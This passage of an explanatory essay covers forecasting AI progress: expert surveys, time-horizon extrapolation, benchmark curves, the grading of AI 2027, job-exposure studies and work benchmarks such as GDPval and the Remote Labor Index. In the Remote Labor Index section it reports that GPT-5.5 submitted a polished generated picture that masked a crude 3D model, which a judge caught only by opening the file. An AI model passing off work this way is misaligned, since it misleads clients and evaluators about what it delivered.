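No single researcher gave these dates. The method behind them, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept nearly unchanged from the earlier rounds, has three steps:

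1. Some respondents name the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI can do something. Others receive fixed periods, such as 10 and 20 years, and give a chance for each.
2. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, which gives that person's chance for every year.
3. They average all the curves. The published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

The third step can use either the average or the middle answer. If three people put the chance of success by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%, the average is 35% and the middle answer is 10%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that using the middle answer changes the combined curve a lot, but reported very low confidence that this is an improvement. That reanalysis of the 2023 data combines the questions about tasks and occupations. In it, the median expert gives full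 automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, a 55-year range that describes expert opinion better than a single date does.

The wording of the question also affects the dates people give, as Sarma and colleagues note. In December 2024, researchers who answered about all occupations gave a date 56 years later than those who answered about all tasks.

The sample is another weakness. For the latest round, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and about 10% replied. Portfolio adds that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws its names from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

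Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast moved 19 years closer while eight years passed. Unbiased forecasters should revise their dates in both directions, but all three revisions went the same way. Three revisions are a small sample, the first was only two years, and the 2023 round drew on six venues instead of two, so the change in respondents may explain part of the shift. The pattern still suggests that researchers had been underestimating the pace of progress.

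### Which tasks came early and which came late

Dates for single tasks are more useful for a timeline because we don't have to wait until the 2040s to check them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the dates from the first survey. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported the 2023 round, and VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* lists the four of that round's 39 tasks that researchers expected to take more than ten years. The last column of the table is a judgement based on public demonstrations, and "claimed" means nobody independent has finished checking the claim.

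| Task | Survey | Even chance by | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker | 2016 | About 2022 | Not met |
| Translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2016 | 2024 | Probably met on time |
| Write a high-school essay that earns good marks | 2016 | 2026 | Met about three years early |
| Build a payment website from scratch | 2023 | 2028 | Probably met early |
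| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 2023 | 2035 | Unclear |
| Wire a new house | 2023 | 2040 | Not met |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2023 | 2045 | Claimed, about 19 years early |
| Write a bestselling book | 2016 | 2049 | Not met |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | Claimed, about 24 years early |

Laundry is the clearest case of a task arriving later than forecast. Household robots were still several times slower than people in early 2026, so matching human speed may be the harder half of the milestone.

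Mathematics is the clearest case of a task that AI has done earlier than forecast. The survey's example of a long-standing problem was a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, accepts that AI seems to have solved it, but warns that formal validation could take several years. Even if that proof fails, 2050 would look like a good forecast only if mathematicians also rejected a great deal of other work by AI.

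Researchers' forecasts on this question had not been getting more accurate. In December 2024 they expected a machine to solve such a problem in about 2054, four years later than they had predicted in 2023. Yet they had moved their forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task five years closer, to about 2042, twelve years before a machine would solve such a problem. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since an AI could outdo every living mathematician and still need years for a problem that has defeated them all. But the gap does suggest that respondents answered each question without comparing it with the others.

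### A panel that keeps answering

Each AI Impacts survey reaches a different set of people, so it is hard to tell whether a shift in the forecasts comes from people changing their minds or from the new sample. The Forecasting Research Institute addresses this by surveying the same group repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public for comparison.

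The panel was less pessimistic about mathematics. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist in solving one. Including assistance makes the milestone much easier to reach, because a solution might qualify if a mathematician got one crucial idea from a chatbot. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap between 2040 and 2054 comes from different expectations rather than different wording.

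Murphy and colleagues also found that about half of the spread in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own stated uncertainty. Knowing which expert is best would therefore still leave a lot of uncertainty about the date.

Some of the panel's questions can't be settled by any test, so they are decided by what panelists themselves later say. On one of these, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. This differs from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because an expert could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported the figure as a probability of rapid progress and later corrected it.

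Websites that let anyone forecast cover more milestones than either survey. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* lists predictions from Metaculus and Manifold in date order. In June 2026 it showed a 49% chance of AGI before 2030 and 57% before 2031. It also showed an 81% chance that a robot would pass Wozniak's coffee test by the end of 2028, although no robot had come close as of February 2026.

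### Extending a trend

The other method needs a measure that has grown steadily, such as METR's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. The milestone could be, for example, a horizon of 167 hours, which is a month's work at 2,000 hours a year.

1. The horizon has to grow by a factor of 167 ÷ 12, or about 13.9.
2. That is 3.8 doublings, because 2^3.8 ≈ 13.9.
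3. Multiplying 3.8 by the doubling time gives the wait.

METR's table of January 2026 gave three doubling times, depending on how far back one starts:

| Trend since | Doubling time | Wait from February 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | About 340 days | January 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | About 500 days | June 2027 |
| 2019 | 196 days | About 750 days | February 2028 |

The dates depend on the calculation's assumptions, including that the starting figure is right. If the true horizon was 6 hours, reaching the milestone would take one more doubling, which would add 89 to 196 days.

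It also assumes that a 50% success rate is enough. By Ord's rule, a model's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, so reaching 80% on month-long tasks would take another 1.6 doublings, or roughly 150 to 320 days.

What counts as "a month's work" also depends on how well the person doing it knows the code. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, notes that the people METR times have never seen the code before. Someone who works with it every day might need only a tenth of the time for some tasks. For those tasks, AI would need another 3.3 doublings, or 300 to 650 days, to reach a month of an insider's work. He adds that METR's tasks are cleanly specified software, hacking and machine learning tasks, which may be what AI does best, so the date is weak evidence of when AI could do a month of messier work.

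The largest assumption is that the trend continues. According to Wiblin, the time horizon doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months since, so the pace could change again. Extrapolation can also go badly wrong. By his figures, Anthropic's revenue had been growing at a rate of 8,400% a year, and at that rate it would equal world GDP in early 2028. That trend has to break because customers will run out of money. Time horizons have no such obvious limit, but there are obvious limits on the computing power and researchers needed to extend them.

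Nobody could currently confirm that AI had met this milestone either, because 167 hours is far beyond what METR's present tasks can measure.

Small changes in the inputs can move a forecast date by years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than give up its AI programmers. Over three months, Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

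Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon such a system would need, from three years to one. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. He made it because a new model had impressed him, so trend extrapolation still involves a good deal of personal judgement.

### Scores that stop at 100%

Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, unlike time horizons, which can keep doubling. A straight line through past scores will eventually pass that limit, and early on it usually rises too slowly. The S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses to compare benchmarks fits better. On this curve, if AI's ability grows by the same amount every year, the odds of a correct answer multiply by the same factor each year.

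Suppose a score rises from 10% to 20% in one year. The odds go from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, which is a factor of 2.25. The table continues both patterns:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| S-shaped curve | 10% | 20% | 36% | 56% | 74% | 87% | 94% |

If the milestone is a score of 90%, the straight line gives year 8 and the S-shaped curve gives a date between years 5 and 6. Todd admits he made the mistake of extrapolating in a straight line in his own forecasts. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, and much more than one from 10% to 12%.

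The curve needs the right upper limit, which may be below 100%. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, the median prediction for SWE-bench Verified was 88% by the end of the year, and the result was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The forecasters had mainly overestimated how much of the benchmark could be solved, rather than AI progress, because faulty problems limited even a perfect programmer to about 84%.

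An S-shaped curve can also predict too low a score when progress speeds up. GPT-5 scored about 26% on FrontierMath in August 2025, and the best score by the end of that year was 40%. An S-shaped curve through those two points predicts about 67% for September 2026, and a straight line predicts about 65%. The actual score was 94%. Epoch AI's corrections to the problems probably explain part of the difference, and two points are too few for a reliable curve. An S-shaped curve offers little advantage over a straight line in the middle of its range.

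### How the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 did

The table lists forecasts from the panel, Todd, the survey about 2025 and *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. LiveCodeBench Pro tests difficult contest programming, and RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning problems.

| What and when | Forecaster | Forecast | Result | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Far too low |
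| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | Far too low |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 | Too low |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% | Too low |
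| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (annual rate) | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too low |
| OpenAI's revenue, 2025 (annual rate) | *AI 2027* | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly low |

Todd concludes that almost everyone expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the general public were the furthest off, and AI researchers did somewhat better. His own forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most people's but still far too low. The leaders of AI companies, by contrast, expected slightly faster progress than occurred. He estimates that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen months.

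The panel's forecasts from spring 2026 show how the error arises. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters predicted 3.5. The experts' forecast implies doubling about every seven months, close to the trend from before 2024. Doubling every four months would have given more than six hours, and Todd had predicted six.

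By his account, AI had already reached three hours in the month the survey opened. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart on 8 May, near the end of the survey, so many participants probably hadn't seen that result.

The experts' longer-range forecast implies even slower progress. They gave AI a 50% chance of reaching an 8-hour horizon by 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Even at one doubling every seven months, AI would go from 1.5 hours to 8 hours by about September 2027. The experts' two medians are consistent only if progress slows sharply after 2026, with the next doubling or so taking years. Some experts may expect that. Others may doubt that METR will still be able to measure horizons that long, or may not have compared their two answers.

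Todd's ranking of forecasters, based on the record from 2025 and 2026, is weak evidence about who will be right in the next few years. It covers a period of unusually fast progress, when people who always expect fast progress were bound to do well. His examples also aren't independent. He says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, and that he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. A forecaster who did this would be too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons alike, so the record is closer to one large surprise than to half a dozen separate ones.

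### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most predictions because it gives numbers and months. Readers mostly treated it as an aggressive forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, found that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, their preliminary figure was about 75%.

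At 65% of the scenario's pace, a milestone it placed 12 months ahead takes about 18 months. *AI 2027* describes AI going from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 moves the period to between late 2027 and mid-2029, and dividing by 0.75 moves it to between mid-2027 and late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo trust this simple adjustment less than their forecast of mid-2028 to mid-2030, which allows for slower growth in computing power and staff.

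The 65% is an average over very different measures, and it depends on the method of averaging. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted.

Time horizons grew at the predicted pace by one standard and at 66% of that pace by another. The two standards differ because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. The authors graded their own predictions, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, so critics can redo the calculation.

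### Benchmarks and effects on the world

Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified but underestimated revenue and the use of AI at work. These cases are the reverse of what one might expect, since a model can do well on a test long before anyone finds a use for it. In the survey about 2025, forecasters predicted only about half of the AI companies' combined revenue. Todd made the opposite mistake only once, with a forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 that he now thinks may be too high.

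Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026, and bold claims that such effects would come soon have done badly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 well-known public predictions, five of which had come due by September 2026. Only the prediction about a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad had come true, when a Google DeepMind system won one in 2025. The four failed predictions were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

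The site is anonymous and deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so its score of one in five doesn't measure how reliable forecasts are in general. It also counts a prediction that comes true a little late as a complete miss. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its AI wrote more than 80% of the company's code, which suggests the prediction about code was about a year too early for that company. That fits Todd's estimate for company leaders. The prediction about radiologists has been wrong for much longer.

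Real-world forecasts are harder to grade than forecasts of benchmark scores because their wording is vague. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would work more like an employee in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo rated that prediction "fairly accurate", but the AI Forecast Ledger marked a very similar claim as a miss.

The errors seem to depend on the kind of effect being predicted. Forecasters underestimated how much people would use and pay for AI, but predictions that it would replace a profession or join the workforce like a person were too early. Replacing a radiologist means handing over every part of the job, including parts that no benchmark measures, whereas buying a subscription takes one decision.

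### Wrong dates and wrong order

A forecaster whose dates are always too late is still useful, because we can correct the dates. If AI had needed 70% of the predicted time for every task, we could multiply every wait by 0.7 and keep the list in the same order. Dividing the waits in *AI 2027* by 0.65 is the same kind of correction.

No single factor can correct the survey forecasts, because the ratio of actual to expected time varies too much between milestones. Researchers in 2016 expected essays to take ten years, and they took about seven, a ratio of 0.7. Laundry had already taken ten years by 2026 against an expected six, so its ratio is above 1.7 and still rising. The claimed solution to a Millennium problem took three years against the 27 expected in 2023, a ratio of about 0.1.

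The researchers surveyed in 2023 also expected AI to wire a house ten years before it solved a Millennium problem. If the proof holds, AI solved one before any robot was close to wiring a house. Getting the order of milestones wrong harms a timeline more than getting a date wrong. Someone who trusted the survey's order would have treated the first robot electrician as an early warning that AI was approaching the hardest mathematics, and would have had no warning.

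Keeping physical and intellectual milestones in separate columns removes the worst of this problem, because each column can have its own correction. Laundry is the only clear physical case in the table, so the evidence for that column is thin, but it suggests later dates. That is a reason to be wary of the forecasts on AI Digest, where people gave an 84% chance that robots will fold laundry for consumers by about 2031. Researchers had given an even chance of something similar by 2022.

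## How a capabilities timeline differs from a forecast of job automation

A robot that could reliably fold laundry in strangers' homes would meet a milestone on a capabilities timeline, but nobody could work out from that how many people laundries will employ in five years. A job automation forecast predicts when, or how far, machines will do the work of given occupations. People often confuse the two, for example when they take a model's score on the bar exam as a sign that lawyers will soon be out of work.

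### Steiner's argument against listing jobs

Steiner expected firms to reorganise around whichever parts of a job AI could do cheaply. Jobs would then not disappear in order of the intelligence of the people who usually do them, and sometimes it would be unclear whether a job had disappeared at all. He therefore considered it naive to expect such an order, as someone who pictures AI as a robot that keeps getting smarter probably would.

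A surveyor might spend two hours inspecting a house and eight hours on calculations and a report. If AI can do the calculations and write the report, the firm may send a less qualified inspector to each house and keep a few surveyors to approve the results. Observers could then agree on all the facts but disagree about whether AI had replaced the surveyors or only their paperwork. "AI replaces surveyors" is therefore a bad milestone. "AI writes a survey report that a mortgage lender accepts, using only an inspector's notes and photographs" is better, because whether AI has reached it doesn't depend on how the firm arranges its staff.

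Schubert replied that people have discussed job displacement for centuries, mostly without reference to AI, and have found the concept useful. It assumes only that a machine reduces the need for human labour, even partially, not that the machine does a task the way a person would. He accepted that tracking specific tasks may be better for some purposes.

Steiner thought this was a good point, but worried that broad measures such as the unemployment rate could miss AI's progress if AI made workers more productive instead of replacing them. He suggested choosing a product, such as a pencil, and measuring each year how many hours of human labour it takes to make one. He expected this to be hard for more varied work, such as writing new software.

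The pencil measure is a good compromise because it records partial displacement without requiring anyone to decide whether a job still exists. But it isn't specific to AI. A faster lathe would also reduce the labor hours, as would buying finished parts if the count excluded the supplier's workers.

### The case for jobs

Nils Nilsson, from whom the Knoxville group had borrowed its goal for human-level AI, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" in a 2005 article for *AI Magazine*. To pass, AI would have to be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably would measure progress.

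Steiner's argument weakens this test less than one might expect, because Nilsson was interested in the jobs machines could do, whether or not employers had handed them over. If someone fixes the list of jobs and writes down what each one involves, later reorganisation doesn't change the test, which makes it a capabilities timeline with jobs as its milestones. These milestones are very large, though, so a machine that could do nine tenths of every job, but not the last tenth of any, might score zero.

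Jobs are also a good place to look for abilities that nobody has thought to test, and *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* examines them for this purpose. A support specialist at a software company, for example, has to learn about new bugs as they turn up, remember which ones the company has fixed, and decide when to ask for help and from whom. A list of exams would not include these abilities. The OECD started from the abilities people use at work for a similar reason.

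Finally, employers judge AI systems' work strictly. They see the work over months rather than in one test, they lose money when it contains mistakes, and they don't care whether a benchmark score goes up.

### How to make a job forecast

A forecast of this kind typically has four steps:

1. List occupations and the tasks in each. American studies mostly use O\*NET, a database from the US Department of Labor.
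2. Judge which tasks a machine could do or speed up.
3. Combine the judgements into one exposure score for each occupation.
4. Estimate what that exposure will do to employment.

The two best-known studies stop before the fourth step.

For *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne worked with a group of machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine O\*NET variables, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. Occupations with a probability above 70% accounted for 47% of American employment. That figure depended on the 70 hand-assigned labels. Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, though many people read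 the figure as a prediction that half of all jobs would vanish.

Ten years later, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks instead of whole occupations in *GPTs are GPTs*, a study led by OpenAI. They counted a task as exposed if a tool built on a language model could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. Both people and a language model rated the tasks. The study found that 80% of American workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half. This is still the most widely cited estimate, according to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026).

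Exposure therefore means something weaker than automation. A worker who finishes a task in half the time still does the task, and may do more of it.

The ratings also depend heavily on the rater. In a study that Lund and colleagues describe, Yin and co-authors applied the same rubric using three later language models, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The ratings differed most for supervisors and for occupations that combine thinking with physical work. Frank and co-authors compared a decade of exposure measures and found that they were weakly, and sometimes negatively, correlated, so an occupation could look safe in one study and threatened in another. Combining several measures worked better than using any single one and accounted for 29.8% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations.

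Short task descriptions may add to the problem. In *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*, Kalamova reports that 12 experts who rated AI on 13 work tasks in 2022 mostly gave higher ratings to the tasks with shorter descriptions. Those tasks may have been easier, or their descriptions may have left out the difficult parts. O\*NET usually describes a task in one sentence. Eloundou and colleagues warned that their analysis would largely fail if a list of tasks describes most jobs poorly.

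### What happens after AI can do the tasks

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) shows how far ability can exceed use. It estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of all job tasks. If prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. The three-quarters figure rests on a generous standard, since most of these robots work only in limited settings and almost none would meet a milestone that requires working in unfamiliar homes. But even for a task that a robot does well, a person may remain cheaper for decades.

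Cost is one of several things that a job forecast has to add to capability. The surveyor's job can show how they combine, using a simple identity:

employment after ÷ employment before = (output after ÷ output before) × (human hours per unit after ÷ human hours per unit before)

Suppose 100 surveyors produce 20,000 reports a year, at ten hours per report and $50 an hour. AI then takes over the eight hours of calculations and writing, which is 80% of the job. It makes mistakes, so a surveyor spends an hour checking each report. Human time falls to three hours. With $10 for the AI, the cost of a report falls from $500 to $160. What happens to employment depends on how many more reports people buy at the new price:

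| | Before AI | Demand rises fourfold | Demand rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per year | 20,000 | 80,000 | 30,000 |
| Human hours per report | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Total human hours | 200,000 | 240,000 | 90,000 |
| Full-time workers (2,000 hours each) | 100 | 120 | 45 |

Demand might quadruple if price had kept most buyers from getting a survey, or rise by only half if lenders already required one for nearly every sale. Employment would rise by 20% in the first case and fall by 55% in the second, even though the AI is equally capable in both. Steiner's pencil measure would fall from ten hours to three either way, so it would track AI's contribution, unlike the employment figures.

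Employment stays level if demand grows by a factor of 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3. If AI became reliable enough to need no checking, human time would drop to two hours, and demand would have to grow fivefold to keep employment level. But if the law required a surveyor to redo every calculation by hand, AI would save very little time.

Reorganisation can make the figures misleading even when total employment rises. Suppose that in the fourfold case the firms give the two-hour inspections to a new kind of worker, and surveyors only check reports. There would then be 80 inspectors and 40 surveyors. Official statistics would show that 60% of surveyors' jobs had gone, although 20 more people were working on surveys than before.

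### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would be better at the job. But in 2025 American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places, as Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress*.

By her account, AI did well on benchmark scans but less well in hospitals, and most tools looked for only one or a few kinds of problem. Regulators and insurers were reluctant to let software read scans without a doctor. Radiologists also spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images, and much of the rest working with colleagues and patients and supervising scans.

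Given that last figure, even a perfect image reader that took over all the interpretation would cut human time per patient by only 36%. Demand would then have to grow by a factor of 1.56 (1 ÷ 0.64) to keep every radiologist employed, and cheaper, faster scans can create some of that demand.

AI could still replace radiologists. Hinton's prediction failed partly because AI was not yet as capable as he expected, and that could change. Regulation, insurance and radiologists' duties beyond reading scans also prevented AI from replacing them. When a job forecast fails, the employment figures don't show which of its assumptions were wrong. Researchers can at least test the assumption about ability separately, using milestones such as whether AI reads unselected scans from a new hospital as well as a radiologist does.

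### Every task and every occupation

AI researchers' own forecasts also depend on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. AI Impacts put its question about every task to only some of the respondents, and asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates ought to be close, but they have never been:

| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap |
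|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | About 2098 | 56 years |

Karnofsky took the gap in the first survey as a sign that the researchers weren't thinking very hard about the questions. The same survey put the automation of AI research at about 2104, even though AI research is one of the tasks machines were supposed to do by 2061. A commenter on his post at first saw no contradiction because they read the earlier date as a forecast of "human-level" intelligence, which need not cover all human labour. The commenter agreed that the dates should have matched after learning that the question had been about every task.

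A more charitable explanation is that the two groups were thinking about different things. Before asking about all occupations, AI Impacts asked respondents about specific ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and had them name one they expected to be among the last to be automated. People who have just imagined the hardest case will probably give a later date, and that date may be better considered. Respondents may also have had laws and customers' preferences in mind, although AI Impacts told them to consider only what was feasible. In that case, part of the gap reflects the delay between AI being able to do a job and being used to do it.

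We can't tell from the answers which explanation is right. In any case, a date from the first question is not a forecast of when people will run out of work. The two are easy to confuse because both sound like "AI can do everything".

### GDPval

Exposure scores are guesses based on task descriptions, whereas OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has AI do the work. It covers 44 mainly digital occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. One task is to prepare a price quotation for a buyer of medical equipment, and another is to combine two field investigators' reports into one report on an insurance claim. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

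Other experts in the same occupation then compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie. When the benchmark launched, they rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

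Later results don't show how much AI has improved relative to people. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led the testing company Artificial Analysis' *GDPval* ranking with 1,890 points, but the ranking compares models only with each other and uses an AI judge.

The 74% also doesn't measure how bad the failures were. A colleague who invents figures a quarter of the time is a problem, even though one whose work is slightly worse than yours that often is not. Human graders agreed with each other in only 71% of comparisons, so their judgements were quite noisy. The blinding was also imperfect, because models have recognisable habits and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

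Each task comes with everything the worker needs to know, which is the most important limitation for job forecasts. On the job, finding out what the client wants can take much of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. Their tasks also exclude work that depends on talking to other people, on private data or on a company's own software.

### The Remote Labor Index

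The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of 240 projects, mostly jobs that freelancers had already completed for paying clients (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The projects, collected mainly through the freelancing site Upwork, include product animations, architectural drawings, music arrangements and data analysis. The freelancers spent a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5 hours on a project, and half of the projects cost $200 or less.

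In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the AI receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The paper reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, much higher than on GDPval.

| Date | Best AI | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
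| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The article lists Claude Opus 5.5 second at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third at 20.8%, so a single model accounts for about half of the latest score.

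Some of the rise reflects better test conditions. Early runs had a budget of $30 per project, and the first evaluations had a one-hour limit. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July, an AI could work on each project for up to 24 hours and use more than 30 professional applications. A second AI reviewed the work and sent it back for corrections. The usual budget was $50, but Fable 5 had $150. Spending $150 on an AI would save little on a typical project, since half of the freelancers charged $200 or less.

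The July tests also show why people still have to judge the work. An AI judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator. The picture was supposed to come from a 3D model, but that model was crude and misshapen, and a judge had to open the file to notice.

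Projects that took freelancers longer were no harder for AI. Current models fail at some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but take only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. METR's time horizon would therefore be a poor guide to which freelance projects AI takes over next.

The Center for AI Safety has pointed out that the top RLI score doubles every three months, and has suggested that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The doubling time fits the four scores, but it has to lengthen soon because the score can't exceed 100%. A score of 41% also doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of remote work, because the test covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes work that involves talking to clients.

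### Trying it at a real workplace

Brand and Burnham argue that even perfect scores on GDPval and the RLI would not mean AI could replace the workers. The tasks are separate and well defined, while a job also requires someone to decide what needs doing. They expect high scores to change office work in the way coding agents have changed programming: people would do less of the work themselves and more delegating and checking.

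Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that GDPval failed as an early warning of automation, because AI caught up with the experts within months of the benchmark's release while the effects on the economy remained small. The article attributes this failure to a general constraint on benchmarks, which have to use clean tasks with clear endings so that researchers can run them quickly and often. It suggests that people instead test AI on their own work and accept less rigorous results.

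Its author, Anson Ho, tested AI on three of his tasks in early 2026. It built a working web page for an economic model, but many of the numbers were wrong. It wrote an article with so many small faults that he would still rather have started again after some forty comments. It did worst at copying a finished article from one website to another, where it invented the footnotes. That task is tedious for a person but requires no expertise.

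Ho estimated a 50% chance that AI could do the last of the three tasks by late 2028 or early 2029. He didn't expect to lose his job then, because he would move on to whatever AI still couldn't do. If AI could prepare better questions for a podcast, for example, he would contribute by asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Forecasts that equate a job with one task therefore tend to predict automation too early. Nobody knows in advance how many times the work can shift like this before nothing is left for the person to do.

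*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) expanded the trial to more of the organisation's regular work, including graphic design and planning research, and applied the standard expected of a human colleague. In October the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two newest, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

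The model that completed 41% of the RLI's freelance projects to a client's satisfaction was still not good enough to work at Epoch AI. These results are compatible because a freelance project comes with a brief and ends with a delivery, whereas Epoch AI's tasks require a model to find out what it needs to know. But Epoch AI is one small research organisation judging AI by its own expectations, and a law firm or a warehouse office might get quite different results.

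### What employment figures show so far

If exposure scores predicted job losses, employment should have fallen most in the most exposed occupations. Dominski and Lee (2025), whose work Lund and colleagues summarise, rated how exposed occupations were to current AI models and compared the American labour market around the start of 2023 and the start of 2025. Employment fell by 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points more in occupations with exposure scores 10 points higher. Working hours also fell, and unemployment rose.

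Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached a different result in Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they linked surveys about chatbot use to official records of pay and hours in 11 occupations exposed to AI. They found no significant effect on either, even though many of the workers were using chatbots.

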